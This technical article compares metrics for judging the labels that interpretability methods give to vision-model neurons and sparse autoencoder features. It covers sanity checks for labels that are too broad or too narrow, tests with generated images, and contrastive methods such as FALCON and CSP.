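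Recall, precision and IoU treat a feature as either active or inactive on each image. So does F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2(a · c) / (Σa + Σc)

F1 always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, because it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

Other metrics can use the activations themselves, without a threshold. Pearson correlation is high when the images with above-average activations are also the ones that show the concept:

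correlation = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (n σₐ σ_c)

Here ā and c̄ are the averages of the two lists, σₐ and σ_c are their standard deviations, and n is the number of images. The simpler mean activation difference (MAD) is the average activation on images with the concept minus the average on images without it.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random positive image ranks above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Oikarinen and colleagues use "AUC" for the version that ranks images by the concept list and treats the active images as positives. Their "inverse AUC", which other papers often call "AUC", ranks images by activation and treats those with the concept as positives. The two versions have opposite weaknesses.

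To see how the metrics differ, suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on 50 of 50,000 images and 0 on the rest. The correct label fits exactly those 50 images, a narrow label fits only 25 of them, and a broad label fits all 50 plus 50 others.

| Metric | Correct label | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
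| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Inverse AUC | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| MAD | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |

AUC hardly penalises the broad label because the 50 images it wrongly covers are a tiny share of the 49,950 images that don't activate the feature. Inverse AUC and MAD hardly penalise the narrow label because the 25 images it misses are a tiny share of the 49,975 images without the concept. F1 avoids both problems because its formula leaves out the images that neither activate the feature nor show the concept.

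The problem is much smaller for common concepts. If the feature were active on 10,000 of the 50,000 images and the broad label fitted 20,000, AUC would fall to 0.875.

### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 metrics can detect labels that are too narrow or too broad. They started with the concept list for a correct label and randomly changed half of its 1s to 0s, which makes the label too narrow. Separately, they randomly changed enough 0s to 1s to double the number of images with the concept, which makes it too broad. A sound metric should give both altered lists a lower score than the original.

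They rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1, then counted the share of neurons on which the score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if this share was above 90% in both checks, in the experiments as well as in theory. The experiments covered eight settings across image classifiers, models that detect attributes of birds, and two GPT-2 language models. The theoretical version used simulated neurons that perfectly matched a concept, with five concept frequencies ranging from about half of the inputs down to 1 in 10,000. The table shows the average shares for 12 of the metrics.

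| Metric | Half removed, experiments | Half removed, theory | Doubled, experiments | Doubled, theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.66% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.73% | 0% | 99.81% | 100% |
| AUC | 94.96% | 100% | 59.18% | 60% |
| Inverse AUC | 52.81% | 60% | 99.99% | 100% |
| MAD | 59.81% | 60% | 99.34% | 100% |
| WPMI | 95.89% | 100% | 58.84% | 100% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.83% | 100% | 60.26% | 43.64% |
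| Correlation | 99.41% | 100% | 99.92% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.45% | 100% | 99.26% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 95.61% | 100% | 99.46% | 100% |
| F1 | 93.68% | 100% | 99.82% | 100% |
| IoU | 93.62% | 100% | 99.81% | 100% |

Only the last five metrics in the table passed. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the precision of the concept list across all levels of recall.

Recall scores 0% because a broader label can't lower it. Removing labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so a single random draw will lower it about half the time by chance. Precision's score of 45.73% therefore doesn't mean that it detects nearly half of the narrow labels, and a score near 50% can be as uninformative as one near 0%.

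WPMI's 58.84% is an average over eight settings. In three of them it never detected the broad label, and in the other five it did so for between 79% and 100% of neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the failures to hyperparameters such as a small λ, which sets how strongly WPMI corrects for frequency. They consider WPMI borderline and advise against using it to test labels, because a good λ is hard to choose when the right answer is unknown.

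F1 did worse than its average on the output neurons of a scene classifier, where removing half of the labels lowered it for only 56.77% of neurons. The threshold for calling a neuron active may be the cause. If far fewer images count as active than show the concept, Σa is small compared with Σc, and F1 behaves almost like precision. Correlation needs no threshold, and it fell for 99.14% of the same neurons.

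### Why rare concepts cause most failures

A theoretical share of 60% means a metric passed at three of the five frequencies. AUC detected the doubled labels when the concept appeared in at least 1 in 100 inputs, but not when it appeared in 1 in 1,000 or fewer. Inverse AUC and MAD failed at the same two frequencies when half the labels were missing. Accepting drops smaller than 0.001 would only move the failures to rarer concepts, because the drop shrinks towards zero as the concept becomes rarer.

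In the experiments, AUC also detected doubled labels more reliably for common concepts. Each bird attribute appeared in at least 5% of the images, and AUC detected the doubled labels for more than 90% of the units in both bird settings. Each ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of its dataset, and AUC detected the doubled labels for only 30% of the units in the final layer of one classifier. Many SAE features are rarer still, so testing their labels requires a metric that also works for rare concepts.

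Random errors are a simplification, since a label that is too broad usually adds related images. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the checks on one ImageNet classifier with real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. They replaced each correct concept with the smallest category above it or the largest one below it. All five sound metrics still gave lower scores for more than 90% of the neurons. AUC detected 52% of the broad labels, up from 17% in the earlier check.

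They also tested whether each metric could match neurons with their known labels. They scored every combination of neuron and label, then measured how consistently the correct pairs outranked the others, on a scale from about 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. With the 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet classifier and their class names, recall and MAD both scored 0.999, almost the same as correlation. When they added units and labels for 400 broader categories, recall fell to 0.08 and MAD to 0.19, while correlation fell only to 0.94.

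The class names alone made the task too easy, because ImageNet's classes are meant not to contain one another. The same is true of the tests in which CLIP-Dissect picked class names for output neurons. These tests show that a method can tell a bus from a banana, but not that it would choose correctly between "bus" and "vehicle".

A metric can pass the checks and still be unreliable in other ways. Cosine similarity passes, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that adding 1 to every activation in a bird model reduced the metric's score on the matching test from about 0.9 or higher to below 0.05, even though this shift doesn't change what a feature responds to. Correlation isn't affected because it subtracts the averages first, and it also had the highest average score on the matching test.

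### Adding the top images to a random sample

To save labelling work, some researchers evaluate a label on only a small sample of images. A random sample would contain hardly any images that activate a rare feature, so they usually take half of the sample from highly activating inputs and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, and this made correlation fail.

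In the earlier example, the broad label wrongly covers 50 of the 50,000 images, so the chance that 25 random images include none of them is 0.999²⁵, or about 97.5%. In those samples, the broad and correct labels have identical concept lists, so no metric could separate them. In the simulations, doubling the labels for a concept with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 lowered the score in only 2.7% of runs, close to the 2.5% expected from this calculation.

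This sampling makes correlation behave more like recall, because most informative images activate the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why many of the GPT-4 explanations that Huang and colleagues tested scored highly in GPT-4's own evaluation but were inaccurate. They suggest weighting the sampled images to correct for the oversampling. That would remove the bias, but with only 25 random images, the result would still depend heavily on whether they happened to include a rare counterexample.

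### Tests with generated images

Annotated datasets contain only some of the concepts that labelling methods can now name. *CoSy* tests any label by generating images of it:

1. An image generator, usually Stable Diffusion XL, makes 50 images from the label, with a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]".
2. The vision model processes these images and a control set of real ones, such as the ImageNet validation set.
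3. Two scores compare the activations. AUC is the probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a control image does. MAD is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation on the control images.

In the terms of Oikarinen and colleagues, this AUC is the inverse version, which often fails to detect narrow labels.

The test depends on a vision model responding to generated images as it does to photographs. *CoSy* compares generated and real images of 50 ImageNet classes in four classifiers. The generated images activated the matching output neurons slightly more on average than the real ones did, but the two ranges of activation overlapped heavily. Correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen ones had averages between 0.44 and 0.49.

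These results show that the method can reject completely wrong labels. They are weak evidence that it can reject labels that are only too broad or too narrow, since a random class name is rarely a broader or narrower version of the right one.

Oikarinen and colleagues point to a more basic problem, which is that the concept list has missing labels from the start. An image counts as showing the concept only if the generator made it from that prompt, and every control image counts as not showing it, even if the concept appears there. The list in their check for narrow labels has much the same problem.

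Suppose a feature responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else. The ImageNet validation set has about 5,900 dog images among its 50,000, and we add 50 images generated from the prompt "dog". The concept list marks only the 50 generated images as dogs. The correct label, "dog", then has an IoU of only 50/5,950, or 0.008, because the other 5,900 active images are counted as containing no dog. Its inverse AUC is a more reasonable 0.94.

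If the prompt is changed to "komondor", the 50 new images activate the feature just as strongly, so IoU and inverse AUC are again 0.008 and 0.94. With a complete concept list, "dog" would have had an IoU of 1 and "komondor" about 0.02. The test can't penalise "komondor" for missing other breeds, because it counts the control images of dogs as images without the concept under either label.

This is why tests with generated images tend to use metrics like inverse AUC and MAD, which the missing labels barely affect. A correct label therefore isn't marked down for the incomplete list, but a label that is too narrow isn't marked down either. Labels that are too broad do score lower. If only half of the images generated for "animal" showed dogs, the label's inverse AUC would be about 0.69.

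Even that penalty depends on the generator producing varied images. If it mostly produced dogs for the prompt "animal", then "animal" would score almost as well as "dog". The test could also fail to separate co-occurring concepts, since nearly all images generated for "spider" might include a web. These two risks are inferences from how the test works, and neither Oikarinen and colleagues nor *CoSy* measures how often they occur.

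*CoSy* acknowledges that image generators can lack some concepts and have trouble with abstract ones like "white objects". A low score may therefore result from poor images rather than a poor label.

One remedy is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combine them into F1, as Huang and colleagues did for language models. Another is to have a separate model check every image, including the control images, for the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues also combined AUC with inverse AUC. This combination passed both theoretical checks, but they say such combinations need more study.

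### Three measures for contrastive labels

Bouanani and colleagues judged contrastive labelling with three measures: Diffusion Mean Activation (DMA), AUC and the Simulation Correlation Score (SCS). DMA and AUC use images generated from the label, as in *CoSy*, while SCS uses real images.

DMA is the average activation on the generated images, divided by the highest activation in the probing dataset:

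DMA = mean activation on generated images / maximum activation on probing images

The division puts features with different activation ranges on a common scale. A correct label can still have a value well below 1, because even real images of the right concept usually activate a feature less than its single best image does.

DMA has no control images, and Bouanani and colleagues say that a mean activation can't show whether a feature is specific to the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues didn't test DMA, but its formula probably biases it toward narrow labels. Suppose a feature responds to pets, with an activation of 0.8 on dogs and 0.6 on cats, where 1 is the maximum. "Dog" gets a DMA of 0.8, while "pet" gets 0.7 if the generator draws as many cats as dogs. The two labels would have equal precision, but the narrower one has the higher DMA. In general, DMA is higher for labels that name whatever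 activates the feature most, even if they leave out much of what else activates it.

AUC compares the generated images with 500 random photographs from COCO. It has the same form as inverse AUC, which detected 99.99% of the broad labels but only 52.81% of the narrow ones in experiments by Oikarinen and colleagues. AUC probably has the same bias here, although they didn't test it with COCO images as the control set. Because AUC depends only on rank, "dog" and "pet" would both score close to 1 for the pet feature, whereas DMA would be higher for "dog".

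AUC is also harder to interpret when a concept is common. If a feature responds to people and 40% of the random photographs show people, even the label "person" would score only about 0.8, because the random photographs of people activate the feature as strongly as the generated ones. A narrower label such as "bride" could score as high, or higher if brides activate the feature more strongly than other people do.

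SCS measures the correlation between the feature's activations on held-out real images and an estimate of how well the label fits each image. The estimate comes from SigLIP, a model that compares images and text much as CLIP does:

SCS = correlation(activation, σ(cosine similarity of image and label))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Since SigLIP scores every image, a poodle in the held-out set can count against "komondor" as a label for the dog feature, and a bear can count against "animal" as a label for the pet feature.

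Correlation passed both sanity checks, so SCS has no obvious bias toward broad or narrow labels, but those checks used accurate concept lists. In the matching test with broader categories, correlation scored 0.94 with human annotations and only 0.70 with SigLIP's estimates. A good metric therefore doesn't make up for errors in the concept list, and some labels may score higher because SigLIP recognises them better.

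The formula may also lower the scores of correct labels for rare features, though the size of the effect is unknown. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1. Without further scaling, the sigmoid is nearly linear over that range and gives values only between about 0.27 and 0.73. SCS would then be close to a correlation with the raw similarities, so small differences among images without the concept would affect the score.

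SCS also has a bias unrelated to breadth. Bouanani and colleagues consider Linear Explanations naturally aligned with SCS because it, too, fits soft concept scores to activations. *CoSy* raises a similar concern about INVERT, a labelling method that selects concepts by AUC and may therefore have an advantage when AUC is also used to test the labels.

DMA and AUC can both reward a label that is too narrow, so if a more specific label raises both, the two results are not independent evidence that it is better. Of the three measures, only SCS could be expected to fall when a label is too narrow. For skin lesions, Bouanani and colleagues had no suitable image generator and used only SCS, with a dermatology model in place of SigLIP. They also caution that none of the measures shows whether people would find a label useful, since a label can score well and still be unintuitive.

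## Do contrastive checks produce more accurate labels?

The main tests of contrastive labels come from the groups that proposed the methods. Kalibhat and colleagues had crowdworkers rate FALCON's labels in 2023, and Bouanani and colleagues ran automated tests of CSP in 2026. Both groups report that their contrastive method did better than the methods they compared it with. But FALCON's studies can't show how much of its advantage comes from the contrast check, and CSP's largest gains are on a measure that probably favours narrow labels.

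### FALCON's user studies

Kalibhat and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, workers saw crops of a feature's highly activating images, its contrast images, and FALCON's six highest-ranked concepts. They judged which concepts fitted the first group but not the second. Three workers judged each concept, and it counted as related unless at least two marked it as unrelated.

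In the table, precision is the share of the top concepts that the workers found related. Recall is the share of all the related concepts that appear among the top ones. The last column gives the recall expected if FALCON had ordered its six concepts randomly.

| Concepts counted | Precision | Recall | Recall for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.62% | 18.72% | 16.67% |
| Top 2 | 92.47% | 36.60% | 33.33% |
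| Top 3 | 88.89% | 52.77% | 50.00% |
| Top 4 | 86.82% | 68.72% | 66.67% |
| Top 5 | 85.60% | 84.68% | 83.33% |
| All 6 | 84.23% | 100% | 100% |

The recall figures are almost useless for judging FALCON. Recall must reach 100% once all six concepts are counted, and with fewer concepts it barely exceeds that of a random order. A large gap was impossible because about five of the six concepts were related for the average feature, so the first concept could account for at most about a fifth of the related ones.

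Precision is more informative. Workers accepted most of FALCON's concepts, including about 95% of those ranked first and 77% of those ranked sixth, so its ranking has some value. The published percentages are consistent with a study of 93 features.

However, the labels passed a test that closely resembles the filter. FALCON had already used the contrast images to delete words, and the workers then checked the remaining words against those same images. A fairer test would have used new contrast images. Kalibhat and colleagues also didn't have workers rate labels made without the filter, so we don't know how much precision it added. The deleted words would probably have done badly, though, since "dog" and "white" fit both groups of images for the komondor feature.

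The scoring rule was also lenient, because it counted a worker who marked nothing as approving all six concepts. The study had no explicit control questions, but Kalibhat and colleagues used a few tasks with poor concepts to check whether workers were paying attention.

The concepts that every worker rejected had an average CLIP score of 0.067, compared with 0.284 for those that every worker accepted. Many of the remaining errors were therefore probably words with little support in the captions. A stricter score threshold might remove these, but not generic words, which tend to score highly.

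In the second study, workers saw the same two groups of images for each of 115 features and chose the best of three explanations. The question was again which explanation described the highly activating images but not the contrast images. Workers chose FALCON's 86.40% of the time, MILAN's 13.47% and Network Dissection's 0.12%. Only FALCON had used the contrast images to produce its explanations.

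The three methods also differ in ways unrelated to contrast images. FALCON lists several words from web captions, while Network Dissection is limited to a fixed list that lacks many animal species. MILAN was a weak baseline, at least by the measures in *CoSy*, which tested it on six models. Its average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, while CLIP-Dissect's ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. MILAN's labels included "white areas" and "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw, so the test may understate its quality. Still, CLIP-Dissect would have been a stronger baseline, and the FALCON study didn't include it.

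The filter also left general words such as "white" and "head" among the most frequent concepts. More specific words were available, since FALCON found 676 different concepts for the 293 feature groups in SimCLR.

*CoSy* independently tests FALCON on 50 randomly chosen neurons in each of several layers of a ResNet-18. FALCON's average AUC was about 0.5, so images generated from its labels activated the neurons no more than unrelated photographs did. Labels that were only somewhat too broad would usually score higher. But the test set FALCON's thresholds to 0, so FALCON also labelled neurons that the original version would have left unlabelled. The result is a good reason not to apply FALCON to arbitrary neurons, but it is weak evidence about how accurately FALCON labels the few features it was designed for.

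### CSP against methods without contrast images

Bouanani and colleagues tested CSP on the 200 features with the highest average activation in each of four models: ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and two SAEs trained on the activations of a CLIP model. SAE-TopK allows only 64 units to be active at a time, while SAE-Vanilla uses a standard sparsity penalty. Each SAE has 49,152 units, so the results describe its most active features and may not hold for rare ones.

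Every feature had 30 pairs of images from the ImageNet validation set, and the candidate labels were the class names of ImageNet-21k. The table shows averages over the four models, with the DMA average calculated from the published figures for each model. DMA and AUC test the labels on generated images, while SCS, given as a percentage, tests them on real ones.

| Method | DMA | AUC | SCS |
|---|---|---|---|
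| SemanticLens | 35.7% | 0.81 | 23.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 0.84 | 23.7% |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1% | 0.87 | 27.6% |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 39.5% | 0.85 | 24.4% |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 40.9% | 0.87 | 24.2% |

CSP at full strength has the highest DMA, about five points above SemanticLens, the method it extends. This is unlikely to be due to chance. Bouanani and colleagues compared CSP with the three other methods feature by feature across all four models, and each comparison had a p-value below 0.0001.

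CSP's lead depends partly on how many images each method uses per feature. CSP does best with 30 or 40, while SemanticLens and CLIP-Dissect do best with 10 or 20. The main comparison gave all three methods 30, and on ResNet-50 CSP led CLIP-Dissect by 3.3 points (34.4% to 31.1%). When each method uses its best number of images, that lead shrinks to 2.2 points (34.4% to 32.2%). On SAE-TopK, the lead shrinks from 4.0 points to 3.6.

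The gains also vary between models. CSP's DMA was more than five points above SemanticLens's on three models, but less than two points above it on ResNet-101. Lowering γ to 0.5 corrected "elephant tree" to "African elephant", but it also reduced CSP's measured advantage. At that setting, CSP only matched CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 and did slightly worse than it on SAE-Vanilla.

### How much do the contrast images contribute?

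CSP differs in several ways from the methods it is compared with, so the best evidence about the effect of the contrast images comes from varying γ alone. On ResNet-50, DMA rose steadily from 28.21% at γ = 0, where CSP ignores the contrast images, to 34.39% at γ = 1. On SAE-TopK, DMA rose from 50.36% at γ = 0 to a peak of 58.42% at γ = 0.9, then fell to 57.21% at γ = 1.

CSP weights images by activation, and SemanticLens doesn't. The published results for γ = 0 are identical to those for SemanticLens on both models, including the standard errors, so that row is probably SemanticLens itself, without the weights. If so, the first step up from γ = 0 adds the weights as well as some projection.

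That first step, to γ = 0.1, raised DMA by only 0.39 points on ResNet-50, so the weights can't explain much of the improvement there. On SAE-TopK it raised DMA by 2.28 points, more than any later step. But DMA rose another 5.8 points on ResNet-50 and 4.6 on SAE-TopK from γ = 0.1 to γ = 1, so the contrast images probably account for most of the increase.

Contrast images helped much less when Bouanani and colleagues used them in simpler ways. The next table compares CSP with subtracting either the contrast images' scores or their average vector. All figures are percentages.

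| Method | ResNet-50, DMA | ResNet-50, SCS | SAE-TopK, DMA | SAE-TopK, SCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens, no contrast images | 28.21 | 19.97 | 50.36 | 29.31 |
| Subtracting scores | 29.56 | 19.91 | 53.44 | 28.82 |
| Subtracting averages | 28.36 | 19.27 | 52.39 | 28.46 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 31.15 | 21.14 | 57.25 | 30.79 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 34.39 | 21.58 | 57.21 | 30.19 |

Both kinds of subtraction raised DMA on both models, though by very little for averages on ResNet-50. Both also lowered SCS. On real images, labels chosen with subtraction matched the features' activations slightly less well than labels chosen without contrast images, so the DMA gains alone don't show that subtraction improves labels.

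It isn't clear why CSP does so much better than subtraction. Subtraction is stronger than full projection, and on SAE-TopK the results were already declining by γ = 1, so subtraction may remove too much. That explanation fits ResNet-50 less well, because DMA was still rising there at γ = 1. Bouanani and colleagues didn't test the other differences between the methods separately.

### More accurate, or only narrower?

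DMA and this version of AUC can both favour labels that are too narrow. Contrast images tend to make labels more specific, so we would expect both scores to improve somewhat even if the labels were no more accurate.

SCS has no obvious bias of this kind, and CSP leads SemanticLens by only 0.9 points on it, 24.2% against 23.3%. The lead is 1.6 points on ResNet-50, 0.9 on both ResNet-101 and SAE-TopK, and 0.1 on SAE-Vanilla. Each method's standard error is about 0.6 to 1.2 points. A feature-by-feature comparison could detect smaller differences than would be expected from these errors, but Bouanani and colleagues report such a test between labelling methods only for DMA.

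SCS rose slightly, so CSP probably isn't just making labels narrower. That should have lowered SCS, as subtraction did. The second half of the projection, from γ = 0.5 to γ = 1, looks less useful than the first. It raised average DMA from 39.5% to 40.9% but lowered average SCS from 24.4% to 24.2%. SCS rose on only one of the four models, ResNet-50.

Linear Explanations, which uses the whole dataset instead of selected contrast images, has a much larger lead on SCS, at 27.6%. CSP closes only about a fifth of the gap between SemanticLens and Linear Explanations. Part of that gap may come from the measure, because Linear Explanations optimises something close to SCS.

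The two measures can disagree sharply about a single feature. One ResNet-101 feature responds to sports played on green surfaces. Linear Explanations labelled it "jade green", and images generated from that label reached only 4% of the feature's maximum activation. CSP labelled it "miniature golf", which reached 21%. When "green court" became available as a candidate, CSP chose that instead, and it reached 23%. "Green court" seems the best of the three labels. But the score for "jade green" may be low partly because the image generator drew pieces of jade. A colour label could also still predict the feature's weaker activations quite well.

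Features with known labels would allow a more direct test. For example, the matching test by Oikarinen and colleagues includes units for broader categories, and a method that always preferred narrow labels would fail on those units. Neither Kalibhat and colleagues nor Bouanani and colleagues tested their filters on units like these.

### Contrastive prompting

The results so far concern choosing a label from a list, but Bouanani and colleagues also tested whether contrast images help a vision-language model write better candidate labels. They gave their two prompts, one with contrast images and one without, to six versions of InternVL, an open family of such models. Each prompt asked for three labels for each of 200 features of an SAE trained on COCO photographs.

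With contrast images, an average of 529 of the 600 labels were distinct, compared with 390 without them. The labels also grew from 10.7 to 13.1 characters. The models repeated themselves less, which is useful if they had been labeling many different features "person" or "outdoor scene". But this doesn't show that the new labels are correct, because a model that made up a new phrase each time would produce 600 distinct labels, and two features that respond to the same thing should have the same label.

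Contrast images raised SCS significantly for five of the six models. The largest relative gain, more than 18%, was for one of the two biggest models. These gains are better evidence of accuracy than the DMA gains because SCS can fall when a label becomes too narrow. They are probably the strongest evidence that contrast images can make labels more accurate, although they depend on SigLIP's accuracy.

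The labels' CLIP similarity changed much less, rising by 1.0% for the highly activating images and falling by 0.6% for the contrast images. Both changes are in the right direction. They may be small because the two sets of images are so alike that most phrases fit both about equally well.

In one example, the highly activating images mostly showed Asian men in business clothes, and the contrast images led to labels about the men's Asian origin. If the feature does respond to Asian origin, someone checking the vision model for bias would want to know. But before relying on the label, we would need to see how the feature responds to Asian people in other clothes and to non-Asian people in business clothes.

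Bouanani and colleagues then added candidates from one InternVL model to the ImageNet-21k class names and reran the labelling methods. The table shows the resulting DMA on ResNet-50.

| Candidates | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | CSP, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class names only | 28.21% | 31.06% | 34.39% |
| Plus labels written without contrast images | 32.40% | 36.37% | 39.10% |
| Plus labels written with contrast images | 34.11% | 38.88% | 41.15% |

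Better candidate labels helped about as much as better scoring, since SemanticLens with the contrastive candidates did almost as well as CSP with only the class names. Most of the gain from new candidates came from generated labels even without contrast images. With CSP, labels generated without contrast images added 4.7 points, and using contrast images added another 2.1.

CSP gained about the same 2.1 points on SAE-TopK, but only 0.3 on ResNet-101 and 0.1 on SAE-Vanilla. Averaged over the four models, its SCS rose from 25.3% to 25.7%, and Linear Explanations' fell from 28.4% to 28.3%.

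These differences are smaller than in the first prompting experiment partly because many features kept a class name as their label. CSP chose generated labels most often on ResNet-50, and even there for only 95 of the 200 features. The two experiments also used different models, so the size of the benefit may depend on how well a standard vocabulary covers the features.

### What do human ratings add?

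Bouanani and colleagues didn't ask people to judge CSP's labels, and they name this as a limitation. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication or a human evaluation of CSP. Recent human studies of other labels give some indication of what such an evaluation might show.

Some of these studies are very small. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on vision SAEs, describes a study that began with 21 participants and covered two features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. Participants named each concept from five highly activating images and then predicted the activations on ten more. The researchers removed the responses of people whose explanations for both features were missing or very unspecific, so we can't use the study to estimate how often people settle on labels that are too general.

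In a larger study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated how well a label correlates with a neuron's activations across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Having people check every image would have cost about $600 per label, so they showed workers 90 images for each label, chosen because they were likely to affect the correlation, and then corrected for the uneven sampling. This reduced the cost to $0.72 per label.

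They compared five methods on 100 random neurons from each of two models, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. One method, MAIA, uses a language model that runs its own experiments on a neuron. The table gives the average correlation between each method's labels and the activations.

| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.125 |
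| INVERT | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.120 |

None of these methods uses a contrast check like FALCON's or CSP's, but the results help in interpreting CSP's scores. Linear Explanations came first on both models even when SigLIP wasn't used to combine the workers' answers, so its lead over CSP on SCS is probably not just a result of using SigLIP as the judge. However, SigLIP was still used to help choose which images the workers saw, and two of the researchers, Oikarinen and Weng, had developed the top two methods.

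The study also supports SCS as a measure, because a similar SigLIP-based score had ranked the methods in much the same order. On the vision transformer the two orders were identical. On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect moved up from fourth to second when the answers were combined without SigLIP. SCS therefore seems reliable for large differences between methods, but CSP leads SemanticLens by only 0.9 points, or 0.009 in correlation. The standard errors in the human study were about that large or larger, so a study of the same size might not detect CSP's advantage.

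Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models did badly partly because they used only highly activating images and produced labels too specific to describe weaker activations. Contrastive checks are meant to solve the opposite problem, labels that are too broad, so a check that favours specific concepts could make an already narrow label worse.

How serious this is depends on which images qualify as contrast images. CSP uses only images that activate the feature below its mean. Suppose a feature responds strongly to komondors and moderately to other dogs. If the other dogs activate it above its mean, they can't be contrast images, so CSP won't penalise the label "dog" because of them. This should usually work for SAE features, which are inactive on most images and so have a mean close to zero. A ResNet channel can be somewhat active on nearly every image, which makes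 its mean much higher, so dogs that activate it a little could count against the label "dog".

A human study could check this for about $1,150, which would cover rating the labels from both SemanticLens and CSP for all 800 features at $0.72 per label. It would cost less if workers skipped the features on which the two methods agree.

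## What other checks can catch a wrong label?

Contrast images are existing photographs, so even a very similar one can differ from the original in several ways. To address this, researchers can use every image in the dataset instead of a selected few, create new images to specification, or test whether the match between a label and a feature could be due to chance.

### Using every image

Methods that use only the top-activating images can miss whatever activates a feature moderately. How much this matters depends on how much the moderate activations affect the model's output.

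Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set one neuron at a time in a ResNet-50 to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then added up the changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

| Images counted, from the highest activation down | Share of the neuron's total effect |
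|---|---|
| 15 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 1.52% |
| 1,000 | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 77.5% |

MILAN uses the top 15 images and CLIP-Dissect the top 100. Each of those 100 images contributes about eight times as much as an average image to the effect of setting a unit to zero, but over 98% of the effect comes from the other images. The top 100 would probably account for a much larger share with an SAE feature, because setting it to zero changes nothing on the many images where it is already zero.

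Linear Explanations, the method that Oikarinen and Weng propose, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ · P(c₁ | x) + w₂ · P(c₂ | x) + …

Here P(c | x) is the probability that image x shows concept c. If komondors activate a feature at 1.0 and other dogs at 0.4, the label "0.4 × dog + 0.6 × komondor" predicts both values.

The probabilities come from human labels where available and otherwise from SigLIP. SigLIP's raw similarities aren't probabilities, so Oikarinen and Weng fit two constants that bring them close to the known labels of ImageNet images. The method then fits the weights on 70% of the images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Starting from the concepts with the largest weights, it adds one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would hardly improve the predictions.

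Predicting a feature's activations from several concepts together can expose a concept that only co-occurs with the right one. In the earlier example, 940 images showed cats without cartons. A weight of 1 on "carton" and 0 on "cat" predicts the carton feature's activations perfectly, and any nonzero weight on "cat" would make the predictions worse for those 940 images.

Oikarinen and Weng also tested their labels by replacing neurons' activations with the values the labels predicted. They report scores more than three times as high as those of earlier methods, probably in part because their labels can contain ten concepts, while the earlier ones contained one.

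### Ranking concepts with INVERT

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) introduced INVERT in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. The method needs images with known labels, and they used the ImageNet validation set, with its 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories from WordNet. INVERT ranks the concepts by AUC, the chance that an image with the concept activates the feature more strongly than an image without it. The highest-ranked concept becomes the label.

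This version of AUC tends to favour narrow labels, and Bykov and colleagues found that a single class usually scored highest. They therefore let users set a minimum share of the dataset that a label must cover. INVERT can also join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and for one ResNet-18 neuron it gave these labels as the minimum rose:

| Label | Share of images covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
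| recreational vehicle OR truck, AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| public transport OR motor vehicle, AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

The AUC fell as the labels became broader, so it can't tell users where to set the minimum.

INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of the output neurons in three ImageNet classifiers, while Network Dissection did so for 19% or 20%. The test probably suited Network Dissection badly, because that method compares regions and these neurons give only one number per image.

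INVERT can choose only among concepts that someone has labelled. It labelled one ResNet-18 neuron "African chameleon". Earlier work had shown that ImageNet models respond to Chinese watermarks, so Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The original dataset had no label for text, so no method of ranking its concepts could have produced this label.

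### Looking at middling activations

People can also look for missing triggers among images that activate a feature moderately. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In about 60% of the training images, the shape's position matched its class, with squares on the left. The six images that most activated the output neuron for squares showed large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. Of six random images with an activation near zero, three showed other shapes on the left. The label "square" was correct but left out the effect of position.

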